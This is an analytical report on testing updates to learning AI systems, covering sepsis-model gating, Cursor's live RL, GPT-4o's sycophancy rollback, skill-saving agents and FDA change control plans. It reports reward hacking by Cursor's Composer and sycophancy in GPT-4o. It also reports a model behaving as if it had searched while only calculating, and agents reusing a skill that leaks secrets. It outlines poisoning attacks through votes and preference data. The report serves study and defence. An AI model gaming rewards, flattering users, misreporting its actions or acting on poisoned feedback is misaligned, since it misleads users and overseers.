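When monitoring suggests an update is needed, the operator can test the update before relying on it. In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs, as on the F-15's open-loop flights. This allows a fair comparison with the existing version on current data at no risk to users, but it cannot show how users will react to the new version.

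Afdideh and colleagues suggest also running old, validated versions in the background. A sudden disagreement between the old and new versions about one group of patients could reveal that someone has fed the system corrupted data that harms its performance for that group without changing the average. They have not yet tested this idea.

In a staged release, the new version serves a small share of users first. Suppose the delivery firm handles 10,000 parcels a day, the new postcode reader makes 3% errors instead of 1%, and the firm takes a week to discover a misread parcel. A full release would cause 1,400 extra errors before the firm discovered any of them, while a release to 1% of parcels would cause 14. If the firm picks the 1% at random, it can also compare them with the rest under the same conditions. But a small release cannot reveal effects that appear only at full scale. For example,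 a new route may be quick when one driver in a hundred takes it but jammed when every driver does.

If the new version performs badly, the operator can roll back to the old one. This restores the parameters, but it doesn't undo changes in users' behaviour or in the data. Suppose the travel-time model spends a week at 4 minutes per kilometre, and drivers get used to waiting round the corner until the parcel is due. When the firm restores w = 2, the drivers may keep some of their new habits, and the logs still contain a week of inflated times. If the firm retrains on those logs, w will rise again.

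In the sepsis experiment, each new batch was added to the training data regardless of the decision on the model. The last batch contained 25,000 deliberately corrupted records. The rules rejected the model trained on it, but the corrupted records stayed in the training data and made up 51% of it. The experiment ended there, so it does not show whether the next version would have recovered. AEGIS records the source and collection period of every batch, so an operator could find and remove the corrupted records.

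### AEGIS: four decisions and an alarm

AEGIS makes two separate judgements in each round. It decides whether to release the new version, and it raises an alarm if the version already in service seems unsafe. Most of the tests for release use a fixed set of 4,067 patients from the first hospital, which the model never trains on. In the sepsis experiment, the rules apply in this order:

- **Reject** if sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases caught, is below 0.65.
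- **Clinical review** if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723.
- **Conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 or there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
- **Approve** otherwise.

The alarm sounds if the released model's sensitivity on the new batch is below 0.65 or clearly below its sensitivity on the reference set, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90.

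The experiment had eleven rounds, numbered 0 to 10. The first six used ordinary data, and Afdideh and colleagues designed the rest to trigger particular decisions:

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First training set | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0 | Approve |
| 1–5 | Same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0.922–0.924 | 0 | Approve |
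| 6 | Half from the second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.922 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Same hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.922 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients, distorted inputs | 0.697 | 0.956 | 0.920 | 1 | Approve, alarm |
| 9 | Same hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.919 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 0.912 | 1 | Reject, alarm |

Round 8 was approved even though its sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's. Under the written rule, it should have gone to review, as round 7 did despite performing slightly better. When comparing simpler versions of their rules, Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that round 8 would have gone to review without the alarm. They attribute the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" attached to the alarm. Their Methods section mentions this deferral but gives no rule for it. The alarm apparently suspends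 the comparison with the first version, which contradicts their statement that the two judgements are independent.

They argue that a threat to the old model strengthens the case for releasing the new one, but this is true only if the new model handles the threat better. The reference set cannot show this, because it contains no patients with distorted inputs. The approval also weakened later alarms, because they compare the released model with its own score at approval, and that baseline fell from 0.753 to 0.697.

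The difference between rounds 7 and 8 is tiny. If sepsis is as common in the reference set as in the first training set, the reference set has about 360 cases, and the two versions differ by about two patients. The tolerance of 0.015 corresponds to about five patients. When Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly resampled the patients, round 7 got the same decision only 59% of the time.

The AUROC barely moved in any round, even when sensitivity fell to 0.428, so the models still ranked patients almost as well as before. The drop in sensitivity probably came from the alert threshold, which the software reset in each round using the training data. Sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions throughout, as they do when a threshold moves. A person reviewing round 7 or round 10 might have needed only to reset the threshold on clean data, but none of the four decisions distinguishes a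 bad threshold from a bad model.

The rules also have a gap. A drift score of 0.5 leads to conditional approval and a score of 0.95 to an alarm, but a score of 0.8 triggers neither, so a change in 80% of the inputs can get less attention than a change in 50%. Afdideh and colleagues left this gap on purpose, to stop the system from switching back and forth between two responses.

Their second experiment is more realistic because it used a real shift in the data. A model that outlines brain tumours learned first from scans taken after treatment and then from scans taken before surgery. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures overlap with an expert's outline. As the model learned from more of the pre-surgery scans, its score on incoming batches rose from 0.89 to 0.93, but its score on a fixed set of 200 post-treatment scans fell from 0.742 to 0.698. A hospital that tracked only current patients would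 have seen an overall improvement, with one small dip on the way. AEGIS rejected all five declining versions because it allowed no fall below the last approved score. With a tolerance of 0.019, all five would have passed, because each approval would have replaced the standard with the new version's score. By the fifth version, this bio-creep would have lowered the standard from 0.742 to 0.707.

AEGIS has not run in a hospital. The rounds designed to trigger each decision show that the software follows most of its rules, but they give little evidence of how well it would detect an unplanned failure. The sepsis model also used data from each patient's whole stay, including how long it lasted, which is not yet known when a warning would be useful. The drift score measures changes only in the inputs, so it cannot detect concept drift.

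### Validating an update inside a control loop

AEGIS does not have to make each decision quickly, and it can be tested on labelled data from thousands of patients. The printer that Chen and colleagues simulated takes a step every 35.5 milliseconds. When the steel changes, old data no longer describe the process, so an update has to be tested on data the machine has just produced. But each one-step prediction can be checked against the correct answer one step later, which makes concept drift much easier to detect.

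Their detector monitors the slope of the prediction error with respect to some of the model's parameters. For the travel-time model, this slope averages about zero while w is right and moves away from zero when a new speed limit makes every trip slower. The detector smooths the slopes over recent steps and raises an alarm when the smoothed values are unusually far from their normal average.

In the simulation, another steel gradually replaced 7.3% of the stainless steel. The detector raised the alarm 239 steps, or about 8.5 seconds, after the change began. An idle copy of the model then learned from 300 new data points while the old model kept running the laser. Both models then made predictions for another 50 points, and the copy took over only if its errors were significantly smaller. Including a wait of 50 steps at the start, the process takes at least 14 seconds, during which the controller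 relies on a model that may no longer be accurate.

The 50 test points come one after another, so they are not independent. Chen and colleagues allow for this by resampling the differences between the two models' errors in blocks of three consecutive points. These blocks are probably too short, because each error covers a forecast of 50 steps and neighbouring points share 49 of them. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with distance, 50 points contain about as much information as three independent ones. The test would then pass far more than 5% of useless updates. Longer blocks would need a longer test, which would keep the outdated model in control for longer.

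The test also checks only whether the new model beats the old one, which is a low standard when the old model is failing. The controller was supposed to keep the molten pool below its maximum depth at least 95% of the time. The pool was too deep in 46% of steps without updates, in 18% with an update at every step, and in 15.5% with tested updates. Even the lowest of these rates is about three times the permitted 5%. The difference between 18% and 15.5% is weak evidence for testing, because it comes from a single simulated print.

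A simpler simulated system was run 30 times with each method. Small updates at every step generally kept it closer to its target than tested updates did, because the tested ones arrived late. The test made little difference to accuracy when the software retrained only a small set of added parameters, but when it retrained the whole model, the test prevented some bad updates and made the results more consistent.

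Each update also means the detector has to learn what is normal for the new model. This takes another 700 steps, or 25 seconds, and until it finishes the detector has no valid alarm threshold. On the simpler system, the detector missed the next change in 9 of 30 runs after whole-model updates, even with the test in place, but missed none when only the small set of added parameters was updated.

Chen and colleagues assume that large changes are rare enough to leave time for this process. If they are more frequent, updates may keep failing the test, and after three failures in a row the system can stop and request human help. Their method does not guarantee that the machine stays stable in the meantime.

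## Language models and agents that learn from their users

Unlike the simulated printer, a language model retrained on live use gets no measurement of whether each output was right. Its developer has only users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, an edit they keep or an irritated reply. Training on these reactions makes the model better at getting favorable ones, which does not always make it more useful.

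### How Cursor retrains its coding model

Cursor makes software in which programmers hand work to an AI agent. It has its own coding model, Composer, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company retrains it on users' sessions by reinforcement learning. One cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version. A cycle draws on billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
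2. Cursor turns the responses into reward signals, numbers that rate what the model did.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) to make well-rated behaviour more likely.
4. The new version goes through test suites, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and its sessions supply the data for the next cycle.

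A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle also lets each version learn almost entirely from its own behaviour. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's sessions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Developers usually train coding models on simulated tasks. Cursor uses live sessions mainly because a simulator can copy a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer's behaviour. A model also sometimes recognises that an environment is fake and tries out tricks to get a higher reward there, according to Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

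Live training gives a less precise signal than simulation, where the model can attempt one task 16 or even 128 times and the attempts can be compared. A real user allows only one attempt, and a bad one wastes their time. Users would also abandon a weak model and stop providing feedback. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulation first and uses live sessions to improve a model that is already good.

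Cursor checked the results for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the outcomes. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These gains are small but believable, though Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and the faster replies may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

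An A/B test can measure the combined effect of many updates much more easily than the effect of one. Suppose users keep 80% of edits, and 20 updates together raise this to 82%, or 0.1 points each. By the formula used earlier for regression tests, detecting the effect of a single update takes

7.85 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.001² ≈ 2.5 million edits

from each version. A version that lasts five hours may not produce that many, so Cursor has to rely on its test suites to stop a bad one. At almost five releases a day, it would use them about 1,750 times a year, which makes test-set wear and bio-creep serious concerns.

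### Two faults in the reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues report two cases.

Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are commands that read a file or run a program. At first, Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

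Broken calls can become more common even if they never earn a reward. Suppose that on hard tasks the model issues 99 valid calls for every broken one. Training ignores the broken calls but penalizes the valid ones, which mostly end in failure, and suppose each update therefore lowers the ratio of valid to broken calls by 10%. After 44 updates the ratio is 99 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.96, so more than half of the calls are broken. At one update every five hours, this takes about nine days. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

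In the other case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer wrote, so the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. For example, if an edit that the user keeps earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0, asking has a higher expected reward whenever the edit's chance of being kept is below 50%, and there is no penalty for asking repeatedly. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing falls steeply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

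A success rate per edit can hide this fault. Suppose users keep 95% of a model's edits on 80 easy requests and half of its edits on 20 risky ones. If the model attempts every request, users keep 86 of 100 edits. If it asks questions about the risky requests instead of making edits, users keep 76 of 80, or 95%. The success rate is nine points higher, but users get ten fewer useful edits.

### When users like the fault

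Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher. Real users want to get their work done and are "less forgiving", so each hack serves as a bug report. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model on the condition that the reward captures what users want. Their argument also assumes that the hack annoys users.

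In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. Many users seem to have liked the change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

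OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

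A small example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' thumbs gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The main signal starts with a weight of 0.80, and each of three changes moves 0.04 of that weight to the thumbs:

| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery |
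|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.660 |
| Any one | 0.76 | 0.704 | 0.672 |
| All three | 0.68 | 0.672 | 0.696 |

An engineer who tested each change alone would find that honesty still paid better. With all three, training would favour flattery.

OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the version.

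The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days can affect many people.

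Real use exposed the problem quickly, which is consistent with Cursor's argument. But users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped cause it, and the A/B test results had supported the release. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over this kind of behaviour even when A/B results look good, and it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

Meta measured the same conflict in a controlled experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, and used the predictions as a third reward alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a weight of 0.1 on this reward, and 28% more to the version with a weight of 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell further at the higher weight, while safety scores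 fell by similar amounts at both. The model's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and when Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for this reward, the model began closing replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. A 28% rise means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and it gives little information about the replies that received none. Users also rarely reward a refusal, even a justified one, so the predictor tended to score valid refusals low. Han and colleagues needed separate scores for helpfulness and safety to see these problems, because the rise in hearts suggested that the model had improved.

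Programmers have a stronger reason than chat users to reject bad work, because their code has to run. But Composer receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it writes the sorting function that drops the last customer, the user may keep the edit, which counts as a reward, and find the error weeks later. Jackson and colleagues expect clearer feedback as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge finished work. That feedback will also come less often, and Cassano expects the time between updates to grow again.

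### How often developers update from live use

Cursor updates its model much more often than the other developers described here. SpaceX has since acquired the company, Cursor announced. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in late November that the product is now called Grok Build. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still features real-time RL but does not give an update interval for the current model, Composer 2.5. The company is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, and each version would need its own tests.

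OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, including the one it withdrew. Meta needed one to two days to train each version in its experiment, but Han and colleagues do not describe a regular schedule. The evidence on xAI's model Grok is weaker. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a retailer's blog post, describes weekly updates based on real-world use, which could involve new weights or only new instructions and software. Intervals between updates range from a few hours to a few months, but these companies are too few to show what is usual in the industry.

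### Users who attack the learning signal

Some users try to change a model on purpose. Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and presented it as a system that would learn from its conversations. Users organised to feed it abuse, and within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but it admitted to a critical oversight in preparing for this kind. Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because Tay would repeat a sentence on request.

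Newer attacks are harder to notice. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that one ordinary user can change a feedback-trained model for everyone, using only prompts and votes. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the attacker can write a prompt that sometimes produces a chosen false answer and sometimes a normal one. The attacker upvotes the false answer and downvotes the normal one, and training on these votes makes the false answer more likely in other conversations. Hillel and colleagues planted invented facts, insecure coding habits and false financial news this way.

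*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can make a language model mention a chosen target favourably or unfavourably by adding false examples to the preference data used to train it, a record of which of two answers people prefer. False examples equal to 1–5% of the data set were enough.

An attacker can supply 1% of a training set with very few messages when honest feedback is rare. Meta's training set had hearts on 10% of its examples, although users give them to only 0.1% of messages. Suppose a million messages receive 1,000 genuine hearts. Another 111 false hearts would make up 10% of all hearts, and therefore 1% of the training set, so attackers would need to put hearts on only about one message in 9,000. Hearts are not the same as preference pairs, so such an attack might not work at this level. But a few very active users can still have influence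 far out of proportion to their number.

A developer can cap how much data any one account contributes, though a group with many accounts can get around the cap. The developer can also test each new version on facts and secure coding practices that users' votes should not change, but these tests protect only the facts and practices the developer thought to include.

### Predicting faults by replaying old conversations

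OpenAI missed the sycophancy partly because it was not measuring it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for finding faults before a new model's release. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The researchers use the resulting rates as forecasts and compare them with the rates in real traffic after release.

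OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the release. They also compared their replay method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods could forecast, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction of change right in 12 of them and the existing tests in seven. The reported median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

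A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate on 8. These kinds are the most important to predict, but a developer does not know beforehand which they will be.

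The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Large errors remained, so most of the gap came from differences between the simulated and real set-ups, and much less from changes in what users asked. Without the set-up differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A retrospective test showed that the audit would still have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

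Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify sessions, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional tests.

Replaying the work of coding agents is harder, because a new command may need files or services that have since changed. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past commands and read-only access to online services. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these resources. Guessing would be expected to give 50%.

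The method tests only one reply at a time, and early experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement. Like shadow running, it leaves out users' reactions to the new model. This matters for sycophancy, which may grow as a user and a model keep agreeing. The method also cannot measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests for rare dangers.

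Even for more common faults, distinguishing a rate of 10 per 100,000 replies from a rate of 20 per 100,000 takes 7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 replies from each version. That is manageable for a release every few months but demanding for one every five hours.

### Agents that save their own skills

Agents with a locked model can also learn, through the memories and skills they save, to please their users in the wrong way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store interactions that received good feedback and reuse them in similar situations.

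*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that an agent's safety can decay as it accumulates memories. In one experiment, no model behaved unsafely without a memory. Over many rounds, one agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60, so a test that stopped at round 50 would have missed the collapse.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces how one bad task can affect later ones. In its example, a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The user wants the hook to send local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The agent saves the procedure as a skill. Much later, when asked for standard hooks, the agent retrieves that skill and installs the script that leaks the files. Without the skill, it would have handled the same request safely.

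In the experiment, each agent worked through 18 tasks in blocks of three, alternating between malicious and harmless blocks, and updated its skills after every block. Mao and colleagues then cleared everything except the skills and set three new harmless tasks. They tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for saving skills on 25 of these task sequences. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the final tasks. In 15 combinations, saving skills made the agent better at harmless work, so a developer who measured only usefulness would often have approved the practice. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, far more than in ordinary use, so the experiment is better evidence that harm can persist than of how often it does.

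Developers can test a skill before they accept it. *VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that help prove that a program meets its specification. When a proof attempt fails, the system first checks whether the skill caused the failure. If so, it revises the skill and has the agent retry the failed cases, along with similar cases not used in the revision. The revision must not break a proof that worked before or alter the program. Finally, it must raise the success rate on a separate validation set.

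The last requirement is weak when the validation set is small. For one proof tool, Jia and colleagues set aside 20 of 200 tasks for validation. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of six of these tasks and always gets the same result on each of the other 14. A revision that makes no difference then has a 39% chance of scoring higher than the old skill by luck. The earlier tests may reject some of these revisions, and running each validation task several times would reject more.

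Hu and Huang (2026), in *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution*, use a simpler rule in a small simulated world. Their agent starts a new task with a saved skill only if the skill has a good enough record in smaller trials and was part of two earlier tasks that passed a full check. They acknowledge that two successes do not guarantee reliability. A skill that fails 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance (0.22²) of passing two independent checks.

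A skill can pass tests of whether it works and still be unsafe, like the leaking Git hook. Mao and colleagues therefore check skills for danger at two stages. When an agent writes a skill, a critic program marks the unsafe passages, and an editing program may delete or narrow them but never add text. When the agent looks up a skill, the software weighs each skill's usefulness against its risk, and it retires skills that repeatedly lead to harm. In their tests, harm in the final tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The edits sometimes removed useful steps, so they also built a version that tries each edited skill on harmless tasks before accepting it. That version reduced harm by 16 points and kept usefulness in the final tasks within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

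Some agents also revise their own tests, and a laxer test could make every later version look better. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent change how it does a task and how it checks the result, but they keep the task's requirements and the rules for accepting changes fixed. A new checking procedure replaces the old one only if a reviewer with fixed instructions prefers its findings on the same outputs, regardless of which report is shown first. A new working procedure has to produce a new output that wins its comparisons, so earlier successes don't count towards its acceptance. On 600 office automation tasks, the method raised the success rate from 22.3% for a single attempt to 37.0%. An agent that had access to the benchmark's real scores while it improved reached 42.6%, so the agent's own checks were still a poorer guide than those scores.

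## Approving changes before they happen: rules in medicine, aviation and defence

Cursor and the developers of self-improving agents decide for themselves which updates to accept. Makers of medical devices and aircraft need a regulator's approval, and regulators have traditionally reviewed each significant change before it reaches users. If a review takes six months, a model that retrains every month will have about six versions under review at any time.

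Regulators can avoid the queue by approving a range of changes in advance, along with the method for testing them. Suppose the delivery firm's travel-time model needed a licence. The regulator could let the firm retrain it monthly on its own trips, as long as w stays between 1.8 and 2.2 and each version predicts 500 reserved trips at least as well as the licensed version did. The firm could then release any version that meets these terms without asking again. The regulator would not see those versions, so a weakness in the agreed test matters more than it would in an ordinary review, where an official can still question an odd result.

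### What a change control plan contains

In the US, this arrangement is called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA outlined the idea in its 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Ordinarily, a manufacturer must file a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If FDA has authorised a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without another submission. FDA's guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts, which FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

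The description of modifications lists each planned change. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, so "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. A manufacturer might plan to retrain on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve the device's performance for a subgroup of its existing patients. The intended use has to stay the same, so a plan cannot turn a tool that looks for pneumonia into one that looks for cancer.

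The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update, including what the manufacturer will tell users. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. The FDA expects the test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from other sites.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. In a webinar on FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained that manufacturers should compare each changed version with the device as it was before any of the changes. This fixed reference protects against bio-creep.

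A similar rule covers competitors. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a PCCP, the competitor must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes. It can use the changed version for comparison only after FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

### Automatic and local updates

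The manufacturer must also state whether people or software will implement each change. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning, but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency before applying. The limits on w in the travel-time model are an example.

A change can be global (the same for every device on the market) or local (fitted to one hospital or patient). The manufacturer should describe the conditions that justify a local change. A local change may suit its patients better, but it is much harder to test. By the paired-test formula used earlier, if 20% of results flip, detecting a ten-point fall in sensitivity takes about 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 157 patients who have the disease. A manufacturer that pools data from 50 hospitals might collect that many in a week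 or two. A single hospital that sees ten such patients a month would need 16 months, and by then its patients or equipment may have changed. A bad global update, however, reaches every hospital at once.

### When a change falls outside the plan

The webinar gave an invented example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and is used with a drug that makes them visible. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version is 20% faster and just as accurate, so the manufacturer records the change in its own files and releases it. Later the manufacturer wants to use a different dose of the drug. The plan does not mention doses, and a new dose could affect safety, so FDA has to review the change first.

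A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol. If a retrained version misses its pass mark by half a point, the manufacturer can keep the old version in service without breaking any rule. If it releases the new version anyway, or lowers the pass mark after seeing the result, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan also usually requires a new submission.

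This makes a PCCP stricter than most of the update gates described so far. Cursor can rewrite its release tests overnight, for good or bad reasons, but a device manufacturer that finds a better test partway through its plan may have to go back to the regulator before relying on it.

### One real update: Fibresolve

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, and sometimes need a surgical biopsy. Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, looks for the disease in CT scans. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 together with a PCCP. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, by Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describes the first update made under that PCCP.

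The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the results of the old and new networks. If any of the three extra values is missing, it uses the first version alone, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients.

Under the plan, the update had to meet the original device's targets again, with sensitivity significantly above 30% and specificity significantly above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to the first version, which meant that the test had to rule out a fall of ten percentage points or more in either measure. IMVARIA had to check subgroups of patients as well. These are the results for all 300 patients:

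| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with the disease | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without it | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals are well above −10, so the update passed. The new version found three more cases and raised three fewer false alarms. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, so the new one must have corrected eight mistakes and made two new ones. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence against a large loss of performance but weak evidence of an improvement. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the gains modest and not statistically significant.

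The reported paired test gives a p-value of 1.00, which looks odd given the eight-to-two split. The test probably compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both. That comparison cannot show which version was right more often.

The ten-point tolerance is generous. IMVARIA based it on the lower end of the confidence interval for the first version's performance, which for sensitivity on these patients is 31.0%, exactly ten points below the estimate. A tolerance chosen this way grows as the original test gets smaller, so a manufacturer with less evidence is allowed a larger decline. The update could have missed about four more patients than its predecessor and still passed, assuming a similar amount of disagreement between the versions.

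IMVARIA had validated the first version on the same 300 patients. Neither version was trained on them, and reusing them once probably does little harm, but testing a third and fourth version on them would raise the problem of a worn-out test set. The scans come from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. Reusing them allows a clean comparison between versions but gives little evidence of how either performs on today's scanners and patients. Both versions caught only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still nearly normal.

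### How many manufacturers use the plans

Fibresolve is unusual in having a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked for PCCPs among the AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found them for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). FDA authorised the first in the third quarter of 2023, so manufacturers had little time to adopt the idea early in that period.

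Dabek and colleagues also checked whether the public documents included the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. All four appeared for 72% of the devices with a PCCP, or about 31 of the 43. For the rest, a hospital may not be able to learn from public documents what could change in the device it has bought, or how the manufacturer will test the change.

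The reasons for the low uptake are unclear. Dabek and colleagues call it a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. Some manufacturers may have no significant change in mind, and others may not yet know what they will want to change, which makes a plan of little use to them. The plans are also optional. If FDA finds a plan deficient, the manufacturer can withdraw it and FDA can still authorise the device, so an applicant in a hurry can drop the plan instead of fixing it.

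### Does any authorised device learn without human release?

There is no well-documented case of an authorised diagnostic AI that keeps retraining itself and deploys each new version without a person's approval, although FDA's rules allow such a device in principle. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the US market as locked, and in October 2026 Afdideh and colleagues wrote that marketed devices are "generally locked". That wording allows for exceptions, which are hard to rule out because there are gaps in the public documents.

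Some insulin pumps come close. In 2023 the FDA cleared one called iLet, whose software starts with only the user's weight, then keeps adjusting the insulin doses to that person without an engineer releasing each adjustment. By this report's definition the pump is an adaptive system. But it adjusts doses by a fixed rule and gets a new glucose reading every few minutes, so it resembles an adaptive flight controller more than a retrained diagnostic model, such as one for sepsis, whose errors might not show up for a month.

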